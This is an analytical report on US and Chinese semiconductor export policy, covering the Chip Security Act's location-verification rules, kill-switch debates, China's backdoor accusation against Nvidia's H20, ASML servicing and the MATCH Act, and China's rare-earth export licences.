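| Adopting the stronger measures | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

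The most important change is to reporting. Under the June wording, Commerce could require companies to check their chips without requiring them to tell BIS when a check failed.

The Act is in the negotiated defence bill released on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would create new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators may have changed the June wording. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act.

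The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

### Audits, attestations and pings

Huizenga's June text is the most recent detailed version. It covers roughly the chips and computers meant for data centres that already need an export licence for China, and it exempts any in the United States. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exporters would have to secure covered chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to an arms-embargoed country.

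Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text lists these ways to comply:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. An American company would also have to show that it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal.
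- **Location pings.** The chip answers a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** Commerce can accept anything that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Germany might only have to attest that it still had its chips, while a little-known reseller in Malaysia might have to accept pings as well. The text neither requires nor forbids Commerce to demand location checks that need changes to a chip's hardware.

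The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover a chip already installed abroad unless someone later re-exported or transferred it.

Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply the information. BIS could use the record to notice, for example, that a firm with room for 1,000 chips had bought 10,000. Commerce wouldn't have to keep the record, but Rehman argues that it should be required to, because the record would also help governments verify a future treaty.

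Breaking these rules would count as breaking American export law and carry the same penalties. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they overburdened American competitiveness, harmed national security, and left it unable to deal with foreign rivals' chips by other means. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### The clause about kill switches

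Huizenga's text does not require anyone to disable a chip. Under one clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area.

The clause establishes that the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches. It does not forbid Commerce to require them or chipmakers to build them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, therefore overstates the clause by describing it as a prohibition on kill switches.

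Under the June text, a later review would examine methods for preventing "unauthorized use", and Commerce could then require the improvements it considered appropriate. Another clause preserves the department's other powers under export law, so the Act would not stop BIS from trying to make remote shutdown a condition of an export licence.

A court might still decide that Congress meant to rule out kill switches under this Act. The clause would also make it awkward for Commerce to impose one without asking Congress first. But it does not guarantee foreign buyers that their chips won't be shut down remotely.

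### Foster's start-up lock

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was preparing a separate bill that would go further. It would have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for keeping them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

Suppose a reseller moves a chip from an approved data centre in Malaysia to Shenzhen. Under the Chip Security Act, the chip might respond to its next ping too slowly or not at all. The company responsible would check for a fault and, if Commerce had made reporting compulsory, tell BIS. BIS could then act against the reseller, but the chip would keep working in Shenzhen.

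With Foster's lock, the chip would check for proof of permission at its next startup, find none and stay off. A reporting system becomes a shutdown system when the chip needs a favourable answer to run. The 5G CATS design does this by giving a chip a short lease to operate each time it passes a location check.

A lock that acts only at start-up would be weaker than a licence that expires, because a chip that was already running could continue until someone restarted it. In a well-run data centre, that might not happen for months. But smuggling a chip usually involves unplugging it, so a start-up lock would take effect when the chip was turned back on, provided that permission to run was tied to a place or a user.

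Foster is still pursuing the idea. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If that means connecting to other chips, an unlicensed chip might still work alone, but its owner could not use it with thousands of others to train a large model.

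### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that could do part of the reporting. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that data-centre operators install on their own machines. The software reports how the chips are used and configured and what errors occur, and the operator sees the results from its different sites on one screen.

According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could prevent smuggling. A year later, in his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026, Huang described Fleet Intelligence as technology that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" to help detect and prevent smuggling.

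As long as Fleet Intelligence is optional, it will mostly monitor honest owners. It could still expose a customer who bought 10,000 chips and reported on only 6,000, but that customer could say the rest were in storage or on a closed network. A legal duty to report would make such gaps more suspicious. It would also change what owners had agreed to, since they installed the software to look after their machines, not to satisfy BIS.

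### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the association's president called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to have the mechanisms evaluated with technical experts before requiring any of them.

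Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view in the interview published on 12 November 2026. He said that when he discussed the technical safeguards with the company's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reproduces Foster's remarks.

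Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is plausible. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and reports that working prototypes exist on H100s. The chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote server, so adding a timed reply takes fairly little extra work.

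The industry has a stronger case on scale, because a prototype on a few H100s does not show that the method would work on millions of chips, across unreliable networks and against owners trying to cheat. The associations also argued that many data centres keep their machines off outside networks, where pings cannot reach them. The Center for AI Safety replies that those sites could use audits or attestations. This answers the objection well but gives up the main advantage of pings, which is that they do not rely on people.

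Although others in the industry object, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in support of the Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected better checks to bring faster export approvals and larger sales. Huizenga's text gives that expectation some support, since it calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have the mechanisms, but it does not require Commerce to relax any controls.

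### Whether location checks lead to shutdown

The Center for AI Safety argues that a location check is neither a kill switch nor spyware. Software that answers a ping cannot slow a chip or reveal what it is computing, and a chip moved to another country would go on working as before. This is correct for the check itself. (Nvidia, which has publicly rejected kill switches, also distinguishes software that the user controls from a hardware backdoor.)

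The group is less convincing about privacy. Under the June text, Commerce could keep its own record of every covered chip's location and user, even if no one suspected diversion. Yet the group says companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of a problem.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that compulsory tracking would make the US government seem to be gaining control over American AI technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the bill, as it then stood, would also have required the Commerce Department to assess other mechanisms, including ones that slowed a chip or shut it off. It also warns that hackers could exploit a flaw in the tracking to locate chips at sensitive government and military sites.

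Adding remote shutdown to chips that can already be tracked would take fairly little technical work. To refuse usage licences to smuggled chips, an authoriser would need a way to identify each chip, regular contact with it and a record of where it should be. Location verification would supply much of this. The missing part would be firmware that stops the chip when its licence expires, which Petrie thought a chipmaker could deploy within a year.

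But requiring remote shutdown would still take a separate decision, and buyers would have some warning, because Congress would probably have to debate it or BIS would have to write it into its rules. Location checks might even weaken the case for shutdown, since BIS would have less need to disable diverted chips if it could find them and cut off the people who sold them. The best reason to doubt that the government would stop at location checks is that some people want both, including Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, who says so openly.

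### Slow deadlines and predictable audits

Rehman, a blogger who supports the Act's aim and claims no legal expertise, thinks the Act is too weak. If the defence bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce's report on possible mechanisms would be due in July 2027, the proposed rules in September and the final rule in December. Stronger measures might not be compulsory until late 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to impose them.

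At the recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing capacity would more than triple in the year before the final rule. Chips exported during that year would need no check unless someone later moved or transferred them. The original 180-day deadline would have shortened this period, but it may have been too ambitious. Even Avellar and Grunewald, who favour stronger enforcement, count a method as "near-term" if governments could introduce it in about a year. As Rehman notes, the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

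Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring diverted chips back for the day, or borrow someone else's. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, in addition to scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The text would allow Commerce to insist on surprise visits but would not require it to.

Auditors would also need to check the chips' identities as well as count them, because a rack of 1,000 chips looks the same whether or not they are the ones the owner bought. The auditors should have each chip sign a fresh random number and compare the chip's identity with the sales record. Unscheduled pings between visits would make it riskier to move the chips back and forth. Under the June text, though, Commerce could accept periodic audits alone.

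## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling H20 chips with hidden functions that threatened users' security. The regulator cited American proposals for location checks as one reason for concern. It published no evidence that anyone could switch off an H20 remotely.

### From clearance to summons

The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. Reactions in China were mixed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), scepticism grew after two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, said that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for sales to resume.

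On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a system. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed using location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

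The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

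A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the maximum fine for a company at that stage was 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), less than the price of three H100s. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater risk to Nvidia. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and private companies became wary of Micron too.

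### The regulator's evidence

The regulator's statement gave two grounds for suspicion. One was that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. They had, but their bill had not passed, and it would not have required kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

The statement also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". It did not name the experts or say where they had written this. The claim may have been a loose reading of think-tank reports, since CNAS had written in 2024 that Nvidia's chips already had many of the features needed for offline licensing. But a chip with those features still can't be shut down remotely until someone writes the firmware to do it.

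The statement did not describe a test of an H20, a suspicious circuit or a chip that had stopped working. Even Pan Helin, a Chinese government adviser, spoke conditionally, telling reporters what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). There is no public sign that the regulator reached a finding.

China could have proved the accusation with one demonstration on a real H20, and it has the chips and laboratories to attempt one. No demonstration has appeared in 16 months, which is some evidence against a hidden switch. The lack of reported shutdowns among smuggled chips is also evidence against one, because the US government has had a strong reason to disable those chips if SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling into China is even roughly right. Neither point is conclusive, because a government with a secret switch might save it for a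 war.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published a fuller reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber was answering the US government as well as China's, since the White House had just confirmed that it was considering chip tracking.

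Reber objects to controls that could disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", which describes a secret mechanism. The owner of a chip with offline licensing would know about the licence, although a buyer with no other source of advanced chips would have little choice but to consent.

Some of Reber's arguments also apply to a publicly known mechanism. One is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can shut down a system. Publishing the design would not remove the danger of lost keys, or of a mistake in the licence check that affected every chip. But Reber goes too far in calling such controls "always" a bad idea. Nvidia's chips already rely on the company's firmware signature, and Nvidia evidently thinks this is worth the risk that a thief could steal the signing key and write firmware that disabled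 the chips (though the thief would still have to get it installed).

Reber also calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The risk depends on the design. If chips shut down on command, a hacker who stole the key could stop every chip within reach. If they shut down when a licence expires, the stolen key would let the hacker keep chips running. To stop them, the hacker would have to block renewals or destroy the authoriser's keys, and the chips would still work until their current licences ran out. A secret switch would be more dangerous than either design, because owners could not prepare for its misuse and outside researchers could not check it for flaws.

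To show what is at stake, Reber lists equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. Shutting down some of this equipment could kill people. But the proposals for usage licences concern high-end data-centre chips, so they would not affect most of the equipment on his list.

Another of Reber's arguments applies only to secret backdoors. He points out that companies and governments rushed to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could expose private data, and that the law expects companies to fix vulnerabilities instead of creating them. Those flaws were accidental, and buyers hadn't been told about them. Buyers would have been told about a published licence check, though it might contain mistakes, as any feature might.

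### The Clipper chip

Reber cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Officials with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. Reber writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that government access undermined users' confidence.

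The Clipper chip's best-known flaw let users defeat the government's access and still encrypt their calls, though it did not let hackers listen in. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated it in 1994. Each call carried a block of data that officials needed to find the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a fake one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average.

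Clipper is therefore good evidence that a built-in control can fail to control anyone, but weaker evidence that such a control exposes users to criminals. It also differs from a usage licence, which does not need to give officials access to private conversations as Clipper did. But Reber is right about confidence. The government announced Clipper openly, although it kept the encryption method classified, but disclosure alone did not make the chip acceptable, and few people wanted to buy it.

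### Optional software and compulsory tracking

Reber rejects the comparison with "find my phone" because phone owners choose to use that software and control it. He argues that a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This argument conflates whether the owner knows about a control with whether the owner can refuse it. The owner would know about a compulsory usage licence but could not turn it off, so Reber's objection about choice still applies.

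Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, on the terms Reber approves of. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that customers would have to opt in to any location check. But Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers. Radar Digital is a minor website, and Huang mentioned no such requirement in his written testimony to the Senate the next day. If the report is true, those customers would lose the choice that Reber used to distinguish good software from a bad kill switch.

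### Why a buyer cannot prove that a chip has no off-switch

The regulator asked Nvidia to disprove a suspicion, which is much harder than proving one. If a hidden circuit stopped the chip when it received a particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, so the chip could pass every practical test and still have the switch.

A laboratory could instead take a chip apart, photograph its circuits and search for perhaps 40,000 transistors among tens of billions. Without Nvidia's design files, it would struggle to distinguish an off-switch from ordinary control circuits. Nvidia could provide the files for comparison, but it would have to hand over its most valuable secrets, and someone would still have to understand the design well enough to spot a disguised function.

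Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so the buyer learns only about chips it can no longer use. If a supplier had altered 1% of a large order, a random sample of 100 chips would have a 63% chance of including an altered one. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance, but destroying that many chips at $25,000 each would cost $7.5 million, plus laboratory fees.

If Nvidia published the firmware's source code, outsiders could look for a licence check or a shutdown command. They would also need to confirm that the published code produces exactly the firmware running on the chip. These checks would not reveal a switch built into the chip's circuits, and a later update could add a licence check or shutdown command to the firmware.

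Keeping chips off the internet blocks shutdown commands sent over it, without the owner having to prove anything about the chips. But it would not stop a built-in timer, and a trigger could arrive in a software update or other file that someone carried in. An owner can test for timers by running some chips without outside contact. If the chips still work after a year of constant use, they do not need renewal more than once a year.

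Together, these methods can make a hidden switch less likely and harder to use, but they cannot rule one out. A government that distrusts Nvidia for other reasons will therefore still have grounds to suspect one, as will a foreign government that buys from Huawei.

### Beijing rations the H200

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for work involving the government or national security.

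The United States then agreed to let China buy the much faster H200, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing was by then preparing to admit a limited number of H200s. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. In August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Each company's US licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under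 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved their import. This figure comes from two unnamed people in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The stockpile had more than half as much computing power as Epoch AI's figures suggest Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

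### DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. They have done well at inference (running a trained AI model), but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it released the code it uses to run the model on them. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each request. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that the requests were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens, but the system had cached most of this input from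 earlier work.

These are good results for a commercial service, and they show that DeepSeek can serve customers without relying entirely on Nvidia. They don't show that it could train its next model on Ascend chips, or how much of its traffic "substantial" refers to. The released code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has kept the option of using them.

DeepSeek said it wanted to help other teams use Chinese computing platforms, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) gives a more practical explanation, which is that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software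 by 2028, or even 2027.

### Suspicion, shortage and industrial policy

China wanted its own chips long before it accused Nvidia. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, traces the effort to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Chinese companies learned then that they could suddenly lose a chip, an operating system or a whole supply chain, and they learned it again when H20 sales were halted in April 2025. Either event gives buyers good reason to avoid depending on Nvidia, whether or not its chips contain a hidden switch.

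Beijing's treatment of the H200 looks more like industrial policy than fear of remote shutdown. Reuters cites a report that officials would approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This would let companies use American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while protecting Huawei's market in inference, where they are strongest. Security could also explain the split, because a shutdown of training chips would delay a model, while a shutdown of inference chips would immediately cut off its users. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500, where a hidden switch would be just as easy to install.

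Chinese companies do not seem very worried either. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who expected Washington to switch off their machines would be unlikely to pay that much. The high price reflects American controls that keep out Nvidia's newer chips and Beijing's decision to hold back H200s it could admit.

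Suspicion probably had its clearest effect in government and security work, where the August 2025 guidance was strongest and even a small risk of sabotage matters. Elsewhere it gave Beijing a respectable reason for a policy it already favoured. The effect could grow if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, because the Chinese regulator could then cite an American law that requires companies to track their chips. In 2025 it could cite only a proposal and unnamed experts.

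## Chipmaking machines and rare earths

Huawei can replace Nvidia in China only as fast as Chinese factories can make its chips, and those factories print their finest circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government can block ASML's sales, and ASML can stop servicing machines it has already sold. ASML may also be able to switch off some of its machines remotely, which would make them a rare product subject to both export controls and remote shutdown.

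### What the machines do

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate and onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use 193-nanometre light, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

An EUV machine makes extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second. Each droplet becomes a plasma hot enough to give off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with extremely smooth mirrors. A machine costs roughly €200 million.

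ASML's main rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, gave up on EUV before it worked commercially. ASML carried on with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It bought Cymer, the American company that makes its light sources, and it gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. A competitor would have to match both ASML and these suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

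ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2023 it has also restricted exports of the better DUV machines, but Chinese factories had already bought many of them. These machines can print finer circuits than one exposure allows if each wafer is exposed several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made an advanced Huawei phone processor this way in 2023.

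### Withholding engineers and parts

Refusing an export licence does not affect the DUV machines already in China, but those machines need constant maintenance. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. The United States already bars its own toolmakers from doing this at advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow it.

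Estimates of how long the machines would last without service are rough. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think all of them would be inoperable within a year. The outcome depends heavily on what the owner does. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each with ten essential parts that fail at random after two years on average. With no spares, only about eight machines would still be working after six months, and probably none or one after a year. If engineers repaired machines with good parts from broken ones, about 70 would be working after six months and just over half after a year.

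Stripping machines for parts would not replace the supplies that every machine uses up, such as special gases. It also requires people who can realign a machine to within nanometres after a repair. ChinaTalk points out that China has many such people because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers for their offices there. If the companies left, chip factories could hire the same engineers at higher salaries, although some specialised work still requires staff from abroad.

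Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and ASML's customers usually get theirs from Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts for chipmaking machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could replace many of the foreign machines that etch wafers and deposit thin layers on them, but not ASML's lithography machines. It suggests that losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China "for some years".

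Withdrawing service therefore acts like a slow shutdown by expiry, except that the machine has no fixed stop date and its owner can look for parts elsewhere.

The effect on AI would be slower still, because the chips those factories had already made would keep running for years after production stopped.

### The reported off-switch in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said ASML could do this remotely and had reassured Dutch officials that it could. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and the Netherlands had run simulations to assess the risk.

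ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg. Its report did not explain how the shutdown would work or who would order it, and no one has demonstrated it publicly. The claim relies on unnamed sources, but it is more specific than China's accusation against the H20 because it identifies the machines, the company able to stop them and the event that would lead it to do so.

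Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable", because they need a constant connection to foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts and software. This suggests that an invader would have trouble running the factories even if there were no off-switch, though it does not confirm that one exists. An invader who cut ASML's network connection might block the shutdown command, but would still need ASML's parts.

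Bloomberg describes a remote shutoff meant to stop anyone who seized the machines from using them, much like the lock on the harvesters from Melitopol. TSMC, as the machines' owner, might well agree to its use. But the report is not evidence that ASML can switch off a machine in China against its owner's wishes. It concerned EUV machines, which ASML has not sold to China, and an older DUV machine may have no such function.

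Using the switch would also cause severe harm, because disabling TSMC's EUV machines would cut off the supply of chips to Nvidia and most other AI chip designers. It would make sense only if that supply were about to be lost anyway. The threat might help deter an invasion, but only if China believed it, and the companies have reason to say little about the switch because customers may not want a machine that its maker can disable.

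### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would pressure American allies to stop their companies from selling or servicing many chipmaking machines in China. House members introduced it on 2 April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five Chinese companies for tighter restrictions and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules.

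The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised version later that month. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, set out this process:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies would list the "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. In choosing the machines, the agencies would consider whether a country such as China could make comparable ones in large numbers.
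2. They would ask allies that make such machines to restrict sales throughout China, refuse nearly all exports to the listed factories and require a licence to service equipment there.
3. If an ally had not done so within 240 days, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to that ally's machines, for example by restricting the American components in them. It could delay this once, by up to 60 days.
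4. If the ally later adopted matching controls, the agencies could lift the American ones. If the ally then weakened its rules, they would have to reimpose them within 60 days.

The restrictions on listed factories could cover foreign-made goods that have "more than zero percent" controlled American content or contain chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern machines would meet at least one of these conditions. As with TSMC, the United States would have power over ASML because the company depends on American suppliers. According to ChinaTalk, a company that broke the rules could face fines, lose access to American technology or have its assets seized.

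ChinaTalk expects the Act to make American chip controls "almost immutable", because no future president could lift them unilaterally. Under the committee text, however, the whole Act would expire after five years.

The annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 includes a weakened version of the MATCH Act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published that morning, reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had predicted the Act might be left out because it was too broad and needed changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the Act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. It is unclear from his summary whether the servicing rule survived.

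If the defence bill became law at the end of December and kept the committee's deadlines, allies would have until late August 2027 to comply, or late October with the extension. That would give Chinese factories most of a year to stock up on machines and parts. Under the committee text, officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could grant the extension.

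### Dutch objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). It called the Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December, as the vote in Congress approached, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington to lobby against the Act. Prime minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given existing rules and agreements.

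China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales there, or 15% to 21% of ASML's total sales in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to $9 billion. But Morningstar thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers because demand is strong.

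Lost servicing income would be harder to replace than lost machine sales, because customers elsewhere have no use for maintenance on machines in China. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That cannot be true of ASML if all its Chinese business, including new machines, makes up only a fifth of its revenue.

The stronger Dutch objection is about sovereignty. The Netherlands already restricts sales to China, and it wants to keep deciding for itself how strict those restrictions should be. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, has also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The Act provides for consultation, but the United States would still impose its rules on an ally that failed to match them by the deadline.

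ChinaTalk compares this with 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such defiance, because negotiations have gone on for years and Europe does not need China to have ASML's machines in the way it felt it needed Soviet gas. That seems right about Europe's interests. But cutting off ASML would also hurt American companies, which need chips made with its machines, so the Dutch may doubt that Washington would carry out its threat to do so.

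### China's threat to retaliate

In July 2026, US lawmakers planned to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington objected, saying that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China has also caused serious disruption by restricting exports. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short. A car factory can come to a halt if it lacks just one of these chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

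ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less strongly to the MATCH Act because it comes from Congress, which would let the president tell Beijing that he had no choice, but acknowledges that China might restrict rare earths anyway.

### China's rare-earth licences

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Most are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Manufacturers use small amounts of some of them to make powerful magnets that keep working at high temperatures. These magnets are used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China does about 90% of the world's rare earth refining and makes more than 90% of the strongest magnets.

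On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers in every country. Officials approved licences so slowly that the early effect was similar to a ban. In May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about 74% lower than a year before. Ford shut a Chicago car factory for a week that month because it had run out of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

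On 9 October 2025, China added five more rare earths to the list and extended its licensing to some goods made abroad. From 1 December, a company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made magnets and related goods to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rule also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets, even if they contained no Chinese material.

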